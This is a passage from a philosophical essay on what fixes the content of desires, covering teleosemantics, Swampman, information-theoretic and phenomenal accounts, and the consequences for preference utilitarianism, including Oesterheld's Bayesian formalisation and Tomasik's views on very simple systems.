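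In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske extended this approach to desire. On his view, a desire for food is an internal state that makes food rewarding, so that the animal repeats the movements that led to it. Suppose two rats press levers for wet mash, which contains both food and water. One learned to press because the mash was rewarding when it was hungry, and the other because the mash was rewarding when it was thirsty. The first rat wants food and the second wants water, even if they now press in exactly the same way.

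An animal's learning history can conflict with its evolutionary history. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but gives them no energy. Their taste for sweet things presumably evolved because sweet foods are usually nourishing, so if evolution determines what a rat wants, saccharin doesn't satisfy its desire. But sweetness was the reward in the rat's learning, so saccharin does satisfy the desire if learning determines what it is. Both histories are physical facts, but a theory of desire still has to specify which one determines what the animal wants.

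### The frog

Philosophers have argued about this problem mostly through the example of a frog. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in the wild is usually a fly. It also snaps at dark, inedible pellets if an experimenter rolls them past. Whether the frog then gets what it wants depends on how we describe its goal.

| The frog wants | It catches a fly | It catches a pellet | Someone feeds it through a tube |
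|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |
| food | satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied |
| a small, dark, moving thing | satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied |

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's detector is for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors, then so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could describe the detector's function either way, and what it represents would depend on which description we chose.

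Millikan's theory implies that the frog's signal represents food. The signal guides a mechanism for catching prey. This mechanism spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with something nourishing. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the same approach with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. What a call represents depends on how the monkeys that hear it respond and on the circumstances in which that response helps them survive.

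Karen Neander argued that the signal from a frog's visual system represents small, dark, moving things, because the system spread by responding to them. Selection can favour a visual system only for responses it actually makes, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a visual mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand has.

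These answers conflict less than they seem to, at least about desire, because Neander's theory covers only what the senses represent. The frog could see a small, dark, moving thing and snap at it to get food, just as a person can see a red light and brake to stay safe. But her argument raises doubt about whether an animal can want something it cannot detect.

Paul Pietroski invented a species to challenge Millikan's theory that evolutionary history fixes what a creature wants. The kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. Selection favoured their taste for red only because the climb takes them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu are seeking a place without snorf. Pietroski thinks they obviously want to see red. They would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among the snorf.

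The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Millikan accepts this consequence and that Carolyn Price defends it. Price argues that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red, so a desire to avoid predators explains the climb better. But she is then choosing between functions by asking which desire would be more reasonable, as Davidson and Lewis did, and this gives up part of what made the appeal to history attractive.

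Even if we ignore the creature's senses, selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. In Neander's example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin let them absorb more oxygen and so graze on higher ground, which improved their food and therefore their health and chances of breeding. Each step helped to spread the trait. Similarly, snapping led the frog's ancestors to catch things, swallow them, absorb nutrients and have offspring. Papineau proposes counting only the most immediate effect that belongs to a mechanism's own part in the larger system. Under his rule, a desire for food is not a desire for offspring, but critics dispute whether the rule always gives a single answer.

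To remove the interpreter, teleosemanticists have to assume that one link in the chain is the function that fixes content. The history contains every link, so Millikan and Neander could agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what its signal represents. The remaining uncertainty is fairly mild, though. All the main candidates give the same result for a frog that catches a fly, and none implies that the frog wants to starve. The philosopher Bergman compares this uncertainty to the vagueness of ordinary words.

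### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson described a case that threatens any theory that relies on history. Particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the usual versions of teleosemantics he has no functions and no beliefs or desires. These versions imply that if he asks for tea and his host pours it away, she hasn't frustrated any desire of his.

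Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no desires. Some defenders of teleosemantics reply that this intuition is unreliable because, in ordinary life, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* presents her definition of function as a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of what people mean by the word. If desire has a hidden nature, as water does, that nature might be historical, in which case a Swampman with desires would be imaginable but impossible. Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have desires, but says that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, which contains no Swampmen.

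On a theory like Dretske's, Swampman might not lack wants for long. If he finds that a certain café serves good tea and starts going back there, he has begun to acquire a learning history. But it would be strange if, over his first afternoon, he came to want tea only gradually while asking for it in the same words throughout.

Other philosophers don't require a history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini bases functions on regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. On Nanay's account, Swampman's traits have functions as soon as he exists, but both accounts have to specify which goals or what kind of success matters.

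### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to define meaningful information mathematically, without appealing to a system's history. They define it as the information about the environment that a system needs to go on existing. Their measure compares what actually happens to the system with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between it and its surroundings. For example, many birds that remember where they hid food would starve if they were swapped into random forests, while swapping rocks between fields would make almost no difference to them.

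A viability function V measures how well the system is maintaining itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, so V is high when the system is very likely to be in one of a few states and low when its possible states are widely scattered. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual system at time τ) − V(scrambled system at time τ),

where τ is the timescale. The amount of meaningful information is the smallest amount that a partial scrambling can preserve without changing V.

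In their example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows where the food is, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. But it can eat anything within one step, so it does equally well without distinguishing the three middle places. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That comes to 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 are meaningless to the agent.

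The measure also allows for error. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would survive better if its information were scrambled, so its ΔV is negative. We therefore don't have to say that it wants to avoid food and does so competently.

But the measure assumes in advance that self-maintenance is the goal, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They note that their own choice, which rewards low entropy, lets a system score well without keeping its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) instead uses a forager's expected lifetime, and *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests several other criteria, including the work an agent expends and its supply of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus.

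The scientist also chooses the boundary of the system, its initial conditions and the timescale. The bird's memory of its food stores may save its life over a year but make no difference over an hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these choices subjective, but suggest making them more objective by picking the combination that gives the highest score. They do not settle which of their scores to maximise. They also hope that the dynamics of a system and its surroundings might one day determine its viability function.

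Even a perfect measure of survival would be a poor guide to many preferences. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. The information that guides them there shortens their lives, so over a long enough period they would score like the mutant bacterium. An evolutionary account does better because it counts reproduction as well as survival. Neither approach explains why someone might give up years of life to finish a book.

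### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

People who think Swampman has wants may care more about his feelings than his functions. Many philosophers think conscious experience depends only on a creature's present physical state. If they are right, Swampman would feel thirst as soon as he existed.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle contrasted saying that he is thirsty with saying that his lawn is thirsty. The first ascribes a real desire to drink, while the second describes the lawn as if it wanted water, because dry grass resembles a thirsty person in some ways. Searle called the first kind of content intrinsic and the second "as-if", and he held that as-if content isn't really content. He argued that without this distinction we could ascribe desires to everything, including a stone that falls as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth.

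We can't tell from the distinction alone whether a frog actually wants things, as Searle does, or is only described as if it did, like his lawn. Searle relied on consciousness to decide this. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, because he may not know that they are the same, and no behaviour settles which description he wants it under. Searle thought only the man's conscious point of view could.

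*Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2022) explains that philosophers long treated consciousness, or what it is like to be in a mental state, as independent of what the state is about. Terry Horgan and John Tienson rejected this separation in 2002. In one thought experiment, a brain in a vat has an experience exactly like Ann's as she looks at a cup of tea. It seems to the brain that there is a cup in front of it, and this experience is accurate only if there is one. The brain has never had any contact with cups, so Horgan and Tienson concluded that the experience has this content by itself.

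They made a similar claim about thought. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether it is about making visits or receiving them, but understanding it one way feels different from understanding it the other way. They also thought it obvious from experience that someone thinking about rabbits isn't thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts, despite what Quine said about translation.

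It doesn't follow that the feeling fixes the content. The feeling might differ because the person has already understood the sentence in a particular way. Kripke considered whether a special experience could make it true that someone means addition and not quaddition. He replied that a feeling, like a headache, doesn't help her work out which answer to give to a sum she has never done. Woodward argues that causal relations alone can't give anything content either. If he is right, we have a reason to look to consciousness, but we still have to explain how consciousness could give anything content.

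### Experience with interpretation

Adam Pautz gives experience a smaller role. On his view, sensory experience has content of its own, but beliefs and desires mostly don't. Their content comes from the interpretation that makes the best sense of a person given her experiences, under constraints like Lewis's. Experience helps fix this interpretation because it determines what is reasonable to believe and want. If Karl seems to see a round thing in front of him, he has a reason to believe one is there, and his pain would similarly give him a reason to want it to stop.

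This gives the interpreter a firmer starting point than light striking Karl's eyes. But it doesn't solve the bubble puzzle alone, because Williams had already assumed that the interpreter knew what Karl perceived. Pautz still needs standards of reason that make belief in the bubble unreasonable. Horgan and Tienson could answer more directly that thinking about a normal world feels different from thinking about a bubble, but only if the feel of a thought is that specific.

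### Desire as feeling

If some feelings are attractive and others unpleasant in themselves, they may settle the direction of a preference. An interpreter who knew how agony felt to a man could hardly treat it as his reward and his relief as a failure. Feelings might also settle the preferences of creatures that can't act, like the ones Strawson imagined, which are rooted to the ground and care about the weather. Their behavior never varies, but if sunshine delights them and rain depresses them, it seems natural to say that they prefer sunshine.

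Fixing the object of a desire is harder. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire begins with discomfort, and that its object is whatever ends the discomfort and the activity it causes. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that, on this view, if he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, he would have wanted the punch. One could reply that the feeling already includes its object, so that Ann feels drawn to tea and not just drawn. But a warm glow at the thought of tea could be attraction to tea, to a hot drink or to a break from work. To know which it is, we would have to know the content of the thought that comes with the glow.

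The strength of a feeling also needn't match the strength of a preference. Ann's choices between lotteries gave coffee a utility of 0.7, although she might enjoy it only half as much as tea. If feelings fix strength, the right figure is closer to 0.5, assuming that she neither enjoys nor dislikes water and that amounts of enjoyment can be compared. If either assumption fails, her feelings may give only a rough ranking. Similarly, a man may dread an injection far more than the disease it prevents and still firmly prefer to have the injection.

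People also want things when they feel nothing. Ann still prefers tea to coffee while she is asleep. Searle argued that an unconscious desire is a brain state that could cause a conscious one. This account works well for Ann, who will want tea when she wakes up, but less well for a man who has always resented his brother and acts to spoil his brother's success, yet would never feel or admit any such wish. If nothing could make the wish conscious, Searle would have to say that the man doesn't have it and only behaves as if he did.

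The strong version of phenomenal intentionality holds that all content is the content of conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* lists Pitt, Farkas and Mendelovici among its few defenders, and an earlier edition of the entry calls it doubtful that there are enough conscious states to account for everything we think and want. The same problem arises even for desires people feel, when those desires involve large numbers. A donor may feel the same about saving 2,000 seabirds as about saving 200,000, yet she would rather save the larger number. Her feelings may explain why she cares about birds, but not why she ranks the outcomes this way. She could derive the ranking from her concern for each bird, but then it comes partly from what it is reasonable for her to want, as it does on Pautz's view.

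### Whether experience needs an interpreter too

All these proposals assume that some facts about experience don't depend on interpretation. Dennett denied this. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he described two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have stopped enjoying the coffee they have tasted for years. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says he would still like the old taste, but the coffee now tastes different to him.

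If both are right, Chase's preferences have changed and Sanborn's haven't. But either man might be misremembering how the coffee used to taste, and Dennett argued that introspection can't rule this out. Studying their brains might show whether the change happened early, near the taste buds, or later, in memory and judgement. For changes in between, Dennett doubted that anything would determine whether the taste had changed or only the man's reaction to it.

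A defender of felt desire can reply that each man still knows how unpleasant he finds the coffee now, even if he can't compare it with the past. That may show that both would rather not drink this cup, but it doesn't show whether Sanborn would enjoy the old taste if he could experience it again.

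## What the question means for an ethics of satisfying preferences

A host who wants to give Sanborn the coffee he prefers has to decide whether to look for a tin of the old blend or try a new one, and asking Sanborn may not settle it. Preference utilitarians face the same difficulty for everyone. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about the greatest total welfare. Jeremy Bentham measured welfare by happiness and suffering, but many later utilitarians measure it by how far individuals get what they prefer.

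Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, illustrates this view with an imaginary universe with only two people. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong as Chris's, it is better that nobody builds any towers.

Reaching this verdict requires knowing which things in the universe have preferences, what they prefer and how strongly. All of this is harder to know if ascribing preferences involves choices by the interpreter. An interpreter who thinks that dominoes want to lie flat would add every domino to Dorothy's side. Another might think that Dorothy loves towers and keeps knocking them down by mistake, which fits the same behaviour but puts her on Chris's side. Doubling every number in Chris's utility function would turn Dorothy's victory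 into a tie without changing anything about Chris.

### Utility functions in a grid of cells

Economists who formalise utilitarianism usually start with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to do without the list. He models the world as a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life. Nothing in the automaton's rule marks any cells as part of an agent. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at some moment. A history is the whole sequence of states the world goes through, and a utility function assigns a number to each history.

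Oesterheld begins with how a scientist might investigate a very odd organism. She could put it in different environments and see what it tends to bring about. But she shouldn't conclude that it wants to increase entropy just because entropy rises around it, since entropy rises around almost everything. She should also be suspicious of very complicated goals. He combines these ideas using Bayes' theorem:

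P(u | str) = P(str | u) P(u) / P(str).

The posterior, P(u | str), is the probability that u is the utility function of structure str. The likelihood, P(str | u), is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose str for those cells. It is high if str is unusually good at bringing about what u ranks highly, and low if many other structures would do as well, because the probabilities of all the structures that could occupy the cells add up to 1. The prior, P(u), is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals higher priors. P(str) is the likelihood times the prior, summed over all utility functions.

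The welfare of a structure in history h is then

U_str = Σ P(u | str) u(h),

where the sum runs over all possible utility functions. To value the whole history, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment.

Oesterheld's likelihood depends on a questionable step, which treats the claim that a structure has a goal as equivalent to the claim that someone with that goal chose the structure. A farmer who wants cheap eggs has a good reason to choose a battery hen, even though the hen doesn't want cheap eggs. A prior that favours simple goals may not solve this, because "more eggs" is a simple goal.

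Oesterheld calls a structure's welfare its expected utility, a term that normally implies an actual utility to estimate. If a doctor thinks there is a 48% chance that an unconscious patient would want surgery, she may later find out whether he did. Oesterheld denies that there is any such fact about a structure. He writes that people only imagine a real utility function behind it, when "the structure itself is all there exists". He also describes the priors as ultimately subjective. Studying the structure for longer therefore wouldn't bring his probabilities closer to the truth, because they don't measure ignorance.

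This also changes the reason for taking an average. The doctor weighs both possibilities because she might be wrong about her patient. If there is nothing to be wrong about, averaging over goals divides moral concern between interpretations, and someone could reasonably divide it differently, for instance by giving all of it to the most probable goal.

### A small calculation

Suppose two cells have ten possible states each, so together they can hold 100 different structures. Suppose also that there are only three hypotheses about the structure they now hold: it is indifferent between all histories, it has goal A, or it has goal B. An indifferent chooser would pick each structure equally often, so the likelihood under indifference is 0.01. Let the likelihood be 0.05 under goal A and 0.10 under goal B.

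| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior | Exchanged prior | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Goal A | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Goal B | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.73 |

With the original priors, likelihood times prior is 0.006 for indifference, 0.015 for goal A and 0.010 for goal B. These add up to 0.031, so the posterior for goal A is 0.015 / 0.031, or about 0.48.

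Suppose only A is achieved in one history and only B in another. Let an achieved goal have a utility of 1 and an unachieved goal 0, and let indifference give every history 0. With the original priors, the structure's welfare is 0.48 in the first history and 0.32 in the second, so a preference utilitarian should bring about A. If the priors for A and B are swapped, the structure's welfare is 0.12 in the first history and 0.73 in the second, so she should bring about B. The structure and the laws of its world are the same in both calculations, so two people could agree about every physical fact and still treat the structure in opposite ways because they disagree about which goal is more plausible in advance.

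The choice of scale can have the same effect. Doubling the utilities for goal B while keeping the original priors doesn't change the preferences they represent, but the history that achieves B is now worth 0.65, more than the other history. Oesterheld acknowledges this and mentions restricting all utilities to the range from 0 to 1, but leaves the problem unsolved.

Adding up the structures causes another problem. A grid of ten cells by ten contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different non-empty sets of cells, and Oesterheld counts the structure on each one at every moment. Most of these sets overlap, as a person's whole body overlaps with her body minus the nose. He relies on meaningless structures having a high posterior probability only of being indifferent. But if each had even a tiny remaining probability of wanting something, together they might outweigh anything that resembles an animal. Oesterheld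 acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. This is hard to check because no computer could carry out the full calculation. In an infinite world the total may not converge, although the difference between two histories sometimes does.

### Very simple systems

Tomasik thinks preferences come in degrees and doesn't rule out very small ones. He might give a tiny weight to a thermostat's preference for 22.5 degrees, but he thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He also thinks a digital thermostat, with its small computer and display, is far more complex than a chemical bond, and that this complexity may add to its moral weight.

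Even tiny moral weights can add up to a large total when there are enough things to count. Suppose a thermostat counts for a ten-millionth as much as the shivering mouse, and a chemical bond for a trillionth as much as a thermostat. A drop of water contains about 3 × 10²¹ bonds between hydrogen and oxygen, so the drop would count for more than 300 mice. In Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik accepts that the basic operations of physics could collectively deserve significant moral weight, although in practice he might keep some separate concern for animal-like beings. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding thinks there are strong reasons to doubt both that suffering exists in such simple systems and that the possibility matters much in practice.

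Tomasik's view follows from how he understands mental concepts. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, he compares a simple system to a waist-high boulder on a beach, which is slightly like a table and slightly like a chair. Adding a wooden back makes it more like a chair, and adding a tablecloth and salt shakers makes it more like a table. He thinks preferences are likewise high-level attributions that fit a system better as it gains more of the features people associate with wanting.

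He therefore proposes valuing a system under every interpretation, weighted by how plausible each is. If frustrating a serious goal has a value of −100, and it is 0.1% plausible that an enemy in a video game has such a goal, then that interpretation adds −0.1 to the value of killing the enemy. In another essay for Reducing Suffering, he suggests weighting interpretations by their simplicity and by whether they would still hold if the system's inputs had been different. He notes that simple computations might then dominate the total, because they occur everywhere in physics.

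Even a system's record of success depends on how broadly the interpreter describes its goals. Suppose 20 programs write data to the same part of a disk, each overwriting the last. If the interpreter describes each program's goal as keeping its own data there, the first 19 goals are frustrated. If the interpreter describes each goal as keeping some data on the disk, all 20 are satisfied until the disk fails.

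The blogger niplav (2023) distinguishes the identification problem of which physical structures have preferences from the location problem of where in those structures the preferences are. If preferences are just tendencies in behaviour, every physical system has them, and they are fully satisfied in any system at equilibrium, such as a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature. If an interpreter treats everyone as fully rational, humans have no frustrated preferences either, and a preference utilitarian would have none left to satisfy.

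Saying that people know an agent when they see one doesn't help much because, as niplav replies, evolution looks enough like an agent to qualify, yet nobody thinks we should spend a large part of our resources on copying and storing DNA. Tomasik raises the same difficulty about companies and nation states, which pursue goals that may not match the conscious desires of any employee or citizen. He doesn't currently care about them apart from the people in them. He also notes, in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, that the intentional stance works well for search engines, and that this alone doesn't oblige anyone to care about them. So even if predictive success did settle which things have preferences, we would still face the moral question of whose preferences should count.

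Another of niplav's objections applies even if both problems have solutions. Someone could have a preference for as many copies of that same preference as possible to exist. If preference utilitarians count new preferences as they arise, the best outcome might be a universe full of systems that want only to be copied. Preference utilitarians could avoid this by counting only the preferences that exist at some chosen time, but then they would have to justify choosing that time.

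### Comparing strengths between individuals

Even if everyone agreed about who has preferences and what each individual wants, adding the preferences up would require a common unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives each person a separate scale with an arbitrary unit. Chris's choices between lotteries might show that he values a tall tower twice as much as a short one, relative to having none, but they couldn't show whether he cares about towers as much as Dorothy does.

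Economists often compare people's preferences by how much each person would pay, which gives more weight to the rich. A billionaire might pay more for a new yacht cushion than a homeless girl could pay for a winter coat. Weighing preferences by bargaining power has a similar fault, since animals, babies and future generations have none and would count only if someone powerful cared about them.

One could instead give everyone's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 100. Tomasik objects by imagining an agent whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. On this scale, the extra cookie counts as much as whether someone else lives a fulfilling life or is tortured for days and then dies. Giving two such agents their extra cookie would therefore outweigh sparing that person the torture.

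Tomasik would rather weigh preferences by their intensity, and he has a rough idea of how a brain might determine it. He pictures a decision as an election among neurons. If 55% favour staying awake to answer a comment and 45% favour going to sleep, the net preference for staying awake is only 10%. When scalding water burns a hand, a large number of neurons take part and the vast majority favour pulling the hand out, so that preference is very strong.

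This would make intensity partly a physical fact, but someone still has to decide which neurons to count, which preference each one's activity supports and whether a larger brain should count for more. Tomasik is unsure how much brain size should matter, though he worries that plants and bacteria might dominate the total if size didn't matter at all. Firing rates don't provide an obvious unit of intensity either, since the value cells in monkeys adapt their firing to the range of offers.

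### Ways to respond

A preference utilitarian could accept that moral judgement is part of interpretation. Tomasik accepts this openly, and calls assigning plausibilities a "long, morally laden, and subjective process". But the view then loses some of its appeal. He favours preference utilitarianism partly because it resembles the Golden Rule and makes morality about what others want rather than what he wants. If his own moral views help to determine what others want, he is deferring to them less than he seems to be.

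Tomasik imagines an artificial mind with an emotional centre that registers torture as terrible, but a fault reverses the signal on its way to the part that controls action, so the creature seeks out torture. He thinks its emotional centre should count for more than its behaviour. In another case, a woman refuses to let anyone kick her knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, although her neurons would on balance accept the trade. Here he is inclined to respect her refusal. Both judgements are attractive, but an interpreter cannot work out from the physical facts about the creature or the woman when to overrule a choice.

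A more cautious response is to count only what all reasonable interpretations have in common, much as McCarthy suggested for ascribing beliefs. If Dorothy's preference is between one and a half and three times as strong as Chris's on every reasonable interpretation, there should be no towers. If the range runs from half as strong to three times as strong, the theory does not settle the question. Nor does it settle the choice between A and B in the grid example, because one interpretation favours A and the other favours B. Both would still favour a history that achieved A and B over one that achieved neither. This response avoids false precision, but it may leave most large decisions open, since they affect many individuals. It also needs a standard for which interpretations are reasonable. If reversed interpretations qualified, the interpretations of any individual would never all agree about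 what was better for them.

Requiring consciousness would exclude thermostats, dominoes and drops of water, assuming that they aren't conscious. It wouldn't determine how strong a conscious creature's preferences are, or settle every question about what it prefers. It also turns a dispute about preferences into one about which things are conscious, which Tomasik thinks is also a matter of interpretation. Some philosophers reject the requirement altogether or in part. Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that an autonomous being could have moral standing even if nothing could be good or bad for it, though he recognises plausible views on which autonomy requires consciousness. Tomasik has some sympathy for alien agents that pursue their goals without feeling anything, and a strict requirement would give those goals no weight.

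The last option is to stop measuring welfare by whether preferences are satisfied. According to Tomasik, the philosopher Peter Singer, once a leading preference utilitarian, has moved towards the view that only consciously experienced events matter. This view makes it unnecessary to track whether the world matches everyone's wishes, but it has drawbacks. It implies that a man who secretly reads his friend's diary doesn't harm her if she never finds out or feels any effect, however much she wanted it to stay private. It also implies that someone with a dying friend would be better off taking a pill that lets him die but makes her believe he is well.

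It also doesn't remove the need to interpret. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapted his earlier formula to a kind of hedonism on which happiness consists in believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. An agent a then has the welfare

H_a = Σ P(u | a) E[u(h) | a],

where E[u(h) | a] is the utility that someone could expect from history h given only the agent's physical state. In Oesterheld's example, Anna wants above all to preserve the environment. Her brain carries traces of what she has read, seen and heard about its poor condition, so the formula counts her as unhappy. If the environment recovered without her knowledge, she would gain under the first formula but not under this one.

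The new formula keeps the old probabilities for what Anna wants and adds assumptions about what she believes. Oesterheld admits that these assumptions are often wrong, because people don't draw every conclusion that the information in their brains supports. For example, Bob has enough information to work out that he has a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year, but he puts it at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although winning the lottery probably pleases people more in the first week than ten years later.

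A hedonist could avoid these problems by counting raw pleasure and pain instead, but she would still need to know which states are pleasant and how to compare them. Tomasik notes that in simple learning programs, a programmer may be able to add the same amount to every reward without changing the program's behaviour. So a reward's sign needn't indicate whether it is pleasure or pain.

### An animal that avoids injury

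Indeterminacy in the grid example doesn't imply indeterminacy everywhere. Suppose a dog burns its paw on a stove. It pulls the paw away, yelps, licks the burn and avoids the stove afterwards. Say the probability of such reactions is 0.1 if the dog wants to avoid burns, 0.0001 if it doesn't care and 0.00001 if it wants to be burned. With priors of 0.3 for avoiding burns, 0.6 for indifference and 0.1 for seeking them, the posterior for avoiding burns is 0.998. If the priors for avoiding and seeking burns are swapped, it is still 0.994.

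These likelihoods assume that the dog is fairly good at getting what it wants, which a reversed interpretation would deny. Tomasik considers another odd interpretation, of a man called Bob, who recoils from an electric shock, says "ouch" and avoids shocks from then on. On this interpretation, Bob didn't suffer and just wanted to do all those things. Tomasik calls it strained because so many of Bob's responses fit suffering better.

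The dog's case is at least as strong as its behaviour alone suggests. Its reactions to heat evolved because they prevented injury, and the burn teaches it to stay away and presumably hurts. People who disagree about whether function, learning or feeling determines what an animal wants can therefore agree that this dog would rather not be burned. Every response above can use that agreement, although a hedonist would count the pain and not the frustrated preference.

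But the same agreement doesn't settle how strong the dog's preference is compared with a child's wish to keep the stove on, or whether animals want to go on living. Tomasik imagines a rabbit that a hunter kills instantly with a shot to the head. Someone could say that the rabbit wanted only what it had done so far and was content to stop. Tomasik thinks this is wrong but finds it hard to explain why, and Singer doubts that animals with no sense of themselves over time prefer not to die. Wounding the rabbit frustrates one of its preferences on any reasonable interpretation, but whether killing it painlessly does too depends on whether preparing for the future, as a rabbit does when it digs a burrow, counts as wanting to have a future.
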